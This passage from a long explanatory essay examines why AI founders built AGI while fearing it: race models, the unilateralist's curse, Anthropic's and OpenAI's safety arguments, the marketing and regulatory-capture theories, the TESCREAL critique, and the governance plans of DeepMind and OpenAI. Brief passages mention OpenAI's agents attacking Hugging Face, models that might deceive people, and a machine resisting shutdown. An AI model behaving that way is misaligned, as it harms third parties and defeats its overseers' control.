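When each team knows only its own ability, a weak team has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. The safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

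Extra teams always increase the danger when abilities are public or when nobody knows them, unless every team is already choosing complete safety. But if each team knows only its own ability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce it. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. This exception gives a founder only limited support, because AI companies publish the test scores of their new models and so know a good deal about one another.

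Enmity, or how bad a team thinks it would be for a rival to win, is the variable most relevant to the founders. In the first row of the table, halving it cuts the five-team risk from 60% to 20%. Yet the usual reason for starting a careful company is that a certain rival's victory would be terrible, which amounts to high enmity. In this model, horror like Musk's in 2016 at the prospect of DeepMind winning would make a team take more risks, even though every team wants to avoid disaster. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

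The model simplifies a good deal by assuming one winner, one moment of danger, no regulator and teams that all have the same values. A principled company could take more precautions than teams take in equilibrium, but it would usually lose unless it was much more able than its rivals.

### Why the most optimistic founder acts

People who all want the best for the world can still do too much of something harmful when any one of them is free to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Each person estimates the value of an action, and some guess too high. If the action is really harmful and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

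1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If the true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person will act wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%. None of them needs to be selfish or biased. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

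Many people knew the argument that AI could end human control, and most of them did not found a company to build it. Some did research, some gave money and some campaigned. The few who did found companies were probably among those who thought it would do the most good, so they had reason to suspect that their estimates were too high. Someone who can't consult the others can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1.

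Founding a company does not fit the model perfectly, because in the model an action has the same value whoever takes it, while founders claim that AGI would be safer in their hands. But their opinion of their own carefulness is also an estimate, and the people who overrate themselves most are the most likely to act on it. A founder also needs investors and staff, who provide some check because they can refuse, but people who think the company is a bad idea don't usually apply to work there.

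*The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that history does not clearly favour conformity, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, seized on this concession. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. The historical record is also a poor guide to existential risks, because nobody would be left to write about a gamble that killed everyone.

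Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people who act independently can avoid the unilateralist's curse if they allow for it. To judge whether AI founders did so, it would help to know whether they asked why well-informed people had declined to do the same thing, and what they did in response to the answer.

### Safety research needs the strongest models

Legg said in 2011 that researchers could not make AGI safe until they understood it concretely. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) turned this into a reason for a company to exist. The essay gives four grounds for working on frontier systems:

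- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing proof.

Anthropic added in a footnote that using another company's model over the internet would not be enough, because researchers must be able to examine a model's internal workings and retrain it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, similarly said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

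Anthropic admitted that this creates a "difficult trade-off". Research done for safety might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but if the most cautious researchers stayed far behind the frontier, work that Anthropic considered vital would slow down dramatically. A company that accepts this argument for one model has the same reason to build the next, because each new model has problems that only people with access to it can study.

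The same essay contains some of the best evidence against the need for frontier models. Before joining Anthropic, some of its researchers had found understandable parts inside AI systems that recognise images, and they later extended the method to small language models. This work did not require the largest systems of the day. In September 2026 Amodei called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". With that kind of access, a researcher might not need to start a company to study frontier systems. However, such evaluators mainly check a company's conduct, and in 2021 no company had offered anyone access on those terms.

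Amodei defends building capable models on the grounds that researchers learn more from them. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them for such dangers, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning might also suggest that slowing down becomes more useful as models improve. He now agrees with that, though he still opposes a halt.

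Experiments could also falsely reassure people. Core Views describes possible worlds ranging from one where existing safety methods are nearly enough to one where safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". It warns that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In the worst cases, Anthropic said, its role would be to prove the danger and "sound the alarm". Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we would stop" if the company came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

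That promise makes the argument testable only if the company says in advance what finding would convince it. Otherwise the company can treat each bad result as another reason for more research. The argument would also fail if methods developed on small models consistently worked on large ones, since there would then be little need to build frontier models for safety's sake. It would fail too if independent researchers with deep access made the same discoveries, since the company would then have little need to own the models.

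### A leading company can influence everyone else

This strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", would let a company reduce the danger even if it did not build AGI first. In his November essay, he wrote that a company can do this by publishing safety methods that others can use, adopting responsible practices that attract talented people, and telling the public about risks so that oversight improves. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

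He also admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Matuschak asked of Core Views why other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. They might copy its faster training methods and ignore the rest. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, reports a claim that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, before it released models that did.

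According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's September essay, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. But President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Later that month, the White House and several companies signed a voluntary accord that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps on evaluators similar to those he had proposed.

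This is some evidence that a leading company can change its rivals' promises, but weaker evidence that Amodei caused the change. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI had just had the worst incident in the industry. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller concession than delaying a product.

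A better test would be whether rivals copy a practice that loses them money or market share when they aren't responding to a law or a scandal of their own. If they copy only practices that sacrifice little of either, the argument is mostly wrong. It would also be much weaker if charities, universities and regulators could spread good practice just as well, since they can do so without building stronger models.

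### The benefits justify the risk

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that because the upside of AGI was so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". It hoped for abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. Amodei was more specific, predicting in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His reasons are also personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

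The argument's premises are that the benefits are enormous, that people can't get them in a safer way, and that they outweigh the danger. The first can be granted for the sake of argument, but the second is doubtful. Core Views mentions AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of AI that was already speeding up biology, and AlphaFold can't take over anything. Narrow systems like it may not cure every disease, but they could provide part of the benefit at far less risk.

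The word "forever" also matters in OpenAI's sentence, because an argument against a permanent ban doesn't rule out waiting twenty years. Hardly any benefit of AGI requires it to arrive this decade. People would die during the wait, though, and AGI might have saved some of them. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If AGI would have saved every one of them, a year's delay would lose about 0.75% of the people alive. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save more of them, on average, than that. This rough comparison leaves out everyone who might be born later, and including them makes waiting look much better.

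Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that delay would not reduce it, can therefore reasonably want to press on. Amodei can't easily take that position, because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He accepts up to a point that this is a reason to delay, and wants to slow the work without stopping it. OpenAI's essay also described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside". If both are boundless, the size of the benefit can't show that the gamble is worth taking.

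In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's essay to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI said it was already becoming more cautious. But a developer who expects great benefits will find it easier to promise future restraint than to give up those benefits now.

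The argument would be false if safer, narrower systems delivered most of the benefits. Slow hospitals, clinical trials and construction could also undermine it by delaying the benefits, no matter how early AGI arrived.

### Who could accept the risk for everyone else

Even a founder who was right on all five counts would be risking other people's lives. A 20% chance of catastrophe would apply equally to a farmer in Kenya who has never heard of the company and owns none of its shares. People often impose small risks on one another without asking, as drivers do, but laws limit those risks and courts can make drivers compensate the people they injure, which would be impossible after an extinction.

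The companies have acknowledged the problem. OpenAI wrote that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity" and called for public consultation on major decisions. Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" and gave this as one reason to slow down. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made the most important decision, which was to build frontier systems. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to leaving such questions to him, because Anthropic is ahead in the race he wants to regulate and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

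Founders have a serious answer, which is that nobody has agreed to a delay either. A patient who dies waiting for a cure is also harmed by a decision that others made. A rule that everyone must consent would block every choice, including the choice to stop. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) similarly warned that government regulation might coerce people who are sceptical of the risks and who may be right. He wanted stronger evidence of danger before supporting more drastic rules. But his concern applies equally to developers, who expose people to a risk they may have good reason to refuse. The two impositions also differ, because a government can end a delay that proves to be a mistake, but nobody can reverse an extinction.

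If unanimous consent is impossible, the realistic alternative is a decision by institutions that the public can remove or overrule. In discussing who should vote in such cases, Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could each take an action that would affect millions of people. Two of the three favour it, while almost everyone else thinks it harmful, and a vote among the three alone seems morally wrong. They add that such a vote can leave out people who could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the action was a bad idea. A meeting of AI company heads has this fault, since it would exclude people who considered founding a laboratory and decided against it.

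National governments have a better claim to decide, but only for their own citizens; Kenyan farmers, for example, cannot vote in American elections. An international agreement would have a stronger claim, but it would be slower and harder to reach. When DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began, no law required their founders to ask permission. They were legally free to start a company, but that did not give them the right to accept a chance of extinction on behalf of everyone alive.

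## Whether fear was the real motive

Someone may have a good argument for building AI but build it for another reason. A founder who believes that AI could end human control may start a company because of that belief, or he may want to build AI anyway and use the danger to explain why he should be the one to do it. Both can be true of the same person. A surgeon can sincerely believe that an operation saves lives, perform it partly for the fee, and mention only the first reason when a patient asks why.

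Statements that founders made in private, or before they had anything to sell, are good evidence that they believed AI could end human control. Choices that required them to give something up are better evidence that they acted on that belief. A founder who brings up the danger only when it supports what he already wants is probably using it as a justification.

Greg Brockman's notes of a call in September 2017 show how hard it can be to separate fear from other motives. Musk had obtained Brockman's private journal through his lawsuit and quoted it in a court filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts in reply. On the call, Brockman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Sutskever suggested that its mission might be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk said it was vital to "tell the story and not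 lose moral high ground". Sutskever had no audience to impress, so his remark is good evidence that he took the danger seriously. Musk was thinking about how their reasons would look, but he could have done so even if those reasons were sincere.

### Fear as advertising

According to the marketing explanation, which Alexander describes but rejects, customers will assume that an AI clever enough to kill everyone is clever enough for their office work. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said in September 2026 that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing", because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported her remarks.

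The timing of the warnings counts against this explanation. Altman and Amodei discussed the danger before they had AI companies, and Legg did so before DeepMind had any product. If the explanation were right, the firms that profit most from AI should also repeat the warnings, but the largest firms mostly play the danger down. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and its chief executive said he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Obsolete shows that some founders became more optimistic as their companies grew. The only specific drawback Altman mentioned in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. The next month Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly because people thought of him as a doomsayer.

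A weaker version of the theory is still consistent with this evidence. Unlike Microsoft, a new laboratory with no customers has to persuade investors, and researchers who could earn more elsewhere, that its work matters. Telling them that the fate of humanity depends on the project may help, and Musk said something similar in his speech to OpenAI's first employees. The warnings also grew louder in 2026 as the listings approached, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, which gave people a new reason to be afraid.

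### Researchers with nothing to sell

The broadest evidence about people outside the companies comes from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. In December 2024 they invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. When they combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

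Most respondents were academics, and Grace and colleagues thought their survey probably included too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less. The belief is therefore common among people who have no AI model to advertise.

Only about a tenth of those invited to take the survey replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to do so. Small changes of wording can also greatly affect the answers. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking part in an earlier round, complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without an explanation of how it would happen. Grace answered that at least one survey ought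 to measure whether most researchers considered the risk a concern, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This doesn't contradict the survey, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more often about something else.

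The companies' publicity may have influenced academics too, and might explain part of the rise from 5% to 10%, but it cannot explain warnings that predate the companies. The survey shows that some people who don't sell AI also believe in the danger, but it doesn't show whether a particular chief executive does.

The survey also shows that researchers' beliefs about AI do little to determine what they think should be done. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The two groups of researchers may differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

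Three of the best-known scientists in the field divide the opposite way from what the marketing theory predicts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio, who had stayed out of the big companies, began campaigning the same year. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Three people are too few to prove much, and Hinton had earned a good deal at Google before he left.

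### Employees who gave up money

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which Alexander reports could have cost him $2 million in equity. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. If he had wanted to make OpenAI look valuable, he could have kept quiet and protected his equity.

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Accounts of what he gave up vary. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, said that he "gave up his equity". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* explains that Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. Giving up shares he could have had by waiting two months was still costly, though he kept his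 equity in OpenAI. That equity could gain value if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, or lose value if it leads to strict regulation.

Coxon also said that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he objected to the race. He wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives chose moderate words for the press but admitted in private to being afraid. He did not name the people he had spoken to, so his account is hard to check. If he is right, the executives understated their fear in public, whereas an advertiser would have exaggerated it.

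That week, Evan Hubinger supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stressed that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic figure. He also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, which is hard to explain as an attempt to attract investors and raise the share price. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Hubinger kept his job, and there are no reports that he gave anything up, so his statement is better evidence of what he believes than of a willingness to make sacrifices for it.

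Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers were over-represented.

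The resignations are strong evidence that the people who resigned believed what they said, but much weaker evidence about the founders. Coxon resigned because he thought both companies were behaving irresponsibly. A leader can share an employee's fear and still refuse to give up anything because of it.

### Distraction from present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out a fuller version of this argument for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for control over automated decisions. They point out that a warning about extinction does not threaten a company's profits, because the company keeps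 making money if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. Meanwhile the company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm its products do now.

Obsolete, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the danger of AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This is evidence against the claim that such warnings were meant as a distraction, since executives who wanted to avoid scrutiny should then have welcomed them.

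Researchers who take extinction seriously also don't seem to lose interest in other harms. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 83% of respondents found the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The evidence against a plot does not refute the complaint about consequences. Money and political attention are limited, and a sincere warning can draw attention away from discrimination or surveillance as effectively as a cynical one. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellow it placed in 2022 with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. The complaint is a reason to spend the money differently, but it is not evidence of why Legg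 or Amodei was afraid.

### Rules that keep out competitors

Regulatory capture means a company shaping the rules in its own interest, often to keep out competitors. Alexander considers this the most popular cynical explanation. The theory is that if AI is so dangerous that only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with it, the government might ban everyone else. Critics on the left popularized it, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later adopted versions of it.

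A company with this plan should support binding rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on AI developers, and the governor vetoed it. *Obsolete* concludes that most of the industry does not want regulation, whatever it has said. The three companies' opposition is some evidence against the theory, though a company could oppose one bill and still want a more convenient one. This evidence does not apply to Anthropic or xAI.

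The case for capture is stronger in the argument over open models, which anyone can download and change. *Open (For Business)*, an academic paper quoted in a reader's comment beneath Obsolete's article, reports that OpenAI argued against opening models above a certain threshold, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued against regulating open-source AI. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main partner, so it stood to gain either way. Fear of misuse is a real reason to keep powerful models closed, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason. Self-interest may therefore better explain which safety rules a company prefers than why its founders feared AI.

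### Money and control

A founder who mainly wanted power would resist limits on his own control and demand caution chiefly from his rivals. Musk's record fits this prediction better than anyone else's. OpenAI claims that during negotiations in 2017 he demanded full control and majority ownership, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and spoke of his children controlling AGI. OpenAI made these claims to discredit Musk, who was suing it, but Sutskever and Brockman had already told him in a September 2017 email that absolute control seemed very important to him.

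At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that people building AGI should not have to produce financial returns, then admitted that xAI was a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's fear of AI grew stronger whenever somebody else was in charge, but did not attack the fear itself, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Savitt was paid to make Musk look bad, but the timing fits his suggestion. Musk was alarmed about DeepMind after it rejected his bid, and about OpenAI after he left it.

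Before the trial, Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert about extinction. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the expert's testimony and called it "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company in exactly the same field. She was deciding what the jury could hear and did not rule on his sincerity. Musk could answer that a careful developer ought to build the technology first, but so could OpenAI, which he was suing for betraying its mission.

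The evidence about Brockman includes Page Hedley's memory of him asking how OpenAI could win, and his own journal entries of 6 November 2017. In the passages quoted in Musk's filing, Brockman concluded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a kind of company that can earn profits while pursuing a public purpose. He also worried about saying that they were committed to the nonprofit, writing that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

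OpenAI replied that Musk had removed the context. He had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, which meant giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time, but they never accepted. OpenAI also said that he knew they preferred a for-profit company, and that they were willing to stay with a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. In the fuller text Brockman ranks a for-profit company first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third.

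The context weakens the accusation that Brockman lied, since he was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break. The entries are still unflattering, because he also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that turning the nonprofit into a company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI later created a for-profit company without Musk. Most of the extracts concern fundraising, control and the fear that Musk would start a competitor. OpenAI chose which passages to print, so the lack of a remark about Brockman's own fortune does not prove that he was not thinking about it. He and Sutskever had admitted in their September email that money influenced them.

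Brockman noted in the journal that Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars, and asked why not, if Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything. Musk may have believed this, but not enough to give up his other ambitions. Critics now apply the same kind of test to all the founders.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, proposed an explanation that requires no dishonesty. In a 2024 paper they argued that the race to build AGI grew out of a group of overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the word TESCREAL:

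- Transhumanism is the wish to improve human beings through technology.
- Extropianism was an especially optimistic form of transhumanism in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform the world.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
- Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong.
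- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great weight, and sometimes overriding weight, to the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies partly to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve the human species by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, the ideologies present AGI as leading to either paradise or extinction. Both prospects make AGI seem like the most important project in the world and make the people AI harms today seem unimportant. Gebru and Torres recommend building narrower systems that engineers can specify and test.

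Loi and colleagues criticise the arithmetic behind the same outlook. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people gives a result that no present injustice can match. They also think such calculations favour dangers that arise in a few simple steps. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but that sequence is harder to put into a formula.

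Many of the founders came from these circles and wanted AGI as well as feared it, as we would expect if the critique is right. Legg, for example, came to the subject through Ray Kurzweil, a leading singularitarian. This background helps explain why people who thought AGI might kill everyone found it natural to build it, when an outsider might have considered leaving it alone.

Its critics reply that the movements disagree with one another, and often with themselves. MIRI, which belongs to this tradition as clearly as any organisation does, wants an international halt to frontier development that leads towards superintelligence, while other followers have founded AI companies. An ideology that leads to both can't fully explain either. Critics also argue that the history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Huxley's opinions on eugenics, for example, have no bearing on whether a machine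 would resist shutdown. They also point out that Turing and Wiener reached the central worry before most of these movements existed.

The danger would also matter to someone who cared only about people alive today. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion of them means an expected 80 million deaths. TESCREAL is most useful as a history of how a small group came to share certain hopes. It is too general to explain one person's reasons, since it would give Hassabis and Musk nearly the same motive.

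### Different answers for different founders

Legg almost certainly believed in the danger, and that belief influenced what he did. In a 2011 interview he gave alarming probabilities and very little reassurance, and he raised the subject with people he might hire. But he was also fascinated by human-level AI, and might well have worked on it even if he had thought it harmless. Hassabis was motivated first by scientific ambition, and fear affected how he hoped to organise the work more than why he did it. DeepMind owed its existence to both men, so fear was one of its causes, but probably not the largest.

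Altman's emails and blog posts from 2015 make it hard to argue that he invented his fear to sell a product. They also show that he wanted to build AGI before Google did. He later talked less about extinction, at a time when speaking frankly about it could do him more harm. He may have changed his mind, but his public statements can't show whether he did. Sutskever's private remarks about existential risk are more convincing evidence of real fear. Brockman seems to have cared about both the mission and winning, and to have seen little conflict between them.

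Fear helped to create OpenAI, but the founders did not pass it on to everyone they employed. Coxon wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Several years earlier, a former adviser to the company had agreed on Twitter, with caveats, that staff did not discuss existential risk widely. This is not very surprising, because OpenAI was competing with Google for a few dozen outstanding researchers and could hardly turn away the ones who thought the danger was nonsense. By the time it employed thousands of people, the founders' motive was a poor guide to why the company did things.

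Amodei has the best claim to have acted on the belief. He was discussing it in 2013, when he had no company to promote, and he left a leading laboratory at least partly because of how it handled safety. Anthropic is the company where fear most plausibly explains the decision to race. Coxon wrote that its staff understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. If that is accurate, their fear is real, but it is also a convenient justification for what an ambitious company would want to do anyway. Coxon also warned that exaggerated suspicion of OpenAI and China could serve as an excuse for pressing on.

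Musk was warning about AI by 2014, before OpenAI existed, and he expressed as much fear in private emails as in his speeches. He was probably sincere, but he has never shown much willingness to let anyone else control the solution. There is little evidence that fear mattered more than rivalry in the case of xAI, which he founded after failing to win control of OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge. Sutskever's earlier remarks make a sincere motive likely, but apart from promising not to make certain products, the company has no public record of giving up anything valuable for safety.

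## Boards, trusts and profit caps meant to keep control of a dangerous technology

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Founders who believed that AGI could give its owner overwhelming power feared that shareholders might press for the release of a profitable but unsafe system, and that anyone who bought enough shares might become more powerful than a government. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each tried to give somebody other than the shareholders the power to refuse shareholders' demands.

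Company law can make it difficult for directors to refuse a buyer, even when they want to. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to own the company, turning him down would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he was offering so much more than their advisers thought it was worth. If the company had owned AGI instead of a social network, the same duty could have pushed its directors to sell to the highest bidder, whatever they expected him to do with it.

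### DeepMind inside Google

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they made it a condition of the sale that Google set up an ethics and safety board, and that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance. But Google now owned the whole company and could replace the people who ran it, so the founders had little to rely on except Google's promise.

DeepMind's oversight board met at SpaceX in August 2015. The meeting led nowhere, and Google would not say publicly who sat on the board. According to Sebastian Mallaby, Musk and Reid Hoffman afterwards used what they had heard there to back a competitor. Overseers were hard to choose because some of the outsiders who knew and cared enough about AGI to supervise DeepMind also wanted a say in building it.

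Hassabis and Suleyman then sought formal independence. Under a plan called Project Mario, DeepMind would have had a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents. If each company's members voted together, each company would have needed at least two of the independents for a majority, so much would have depended on who chose the independents.

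The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. But DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and it was asking Google to keep funding a laboratory that Google would no longer control. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both.

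The ban on military use also weakened. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with armed forces, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

### OpenAI's first plans for a board

Before OpenAI had a name, Altman wanted its board to be able to veto the release of dangerous technology. He described the plan on 20 November 2015, in emails that OpenAI (2024) published to answer Musk's lawsuit. The laboratory would be a nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever as directors, and the board would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

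The rule covered releasing a dangerous system but not building one. It would also have left the decision mostly to people running or funding the laboratory, since the three founders could outvote the two outsiders. Musk replied within the hour that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company in 2017 because they believed they needed billions of dollars for compute. Shivon Zilis, a go-between in the negotiations, reported that Musk was close to immovable on owning 50% to 60% of it. In an email that September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would fill three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 members or,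 more probably, 16, which would give him 25% of the influence, the least he was comfortable with.

Musk's own rules made the board's growth uncertain. Nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, a candidate needed six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have rejected every candidate and kept their majority indefinitely. Musk thought the details hardly mattered because, in his experience, good boards almost never had disputes that were decided by a single vote.

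Sutskever and Brockman replied to this plan in their email of 20 September, warning of an "AGI dictatorship". They pointed out that Musk said he hated being a chief executive, yet insisted on the title so everybody would know he was in charge. He had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once a company was really on course for AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire.

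Musk ended the talks within minutes. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, according to an email from the court record reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The following January, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". OpenAI opened a for-profit arm fourteen months later.

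### The profit cap

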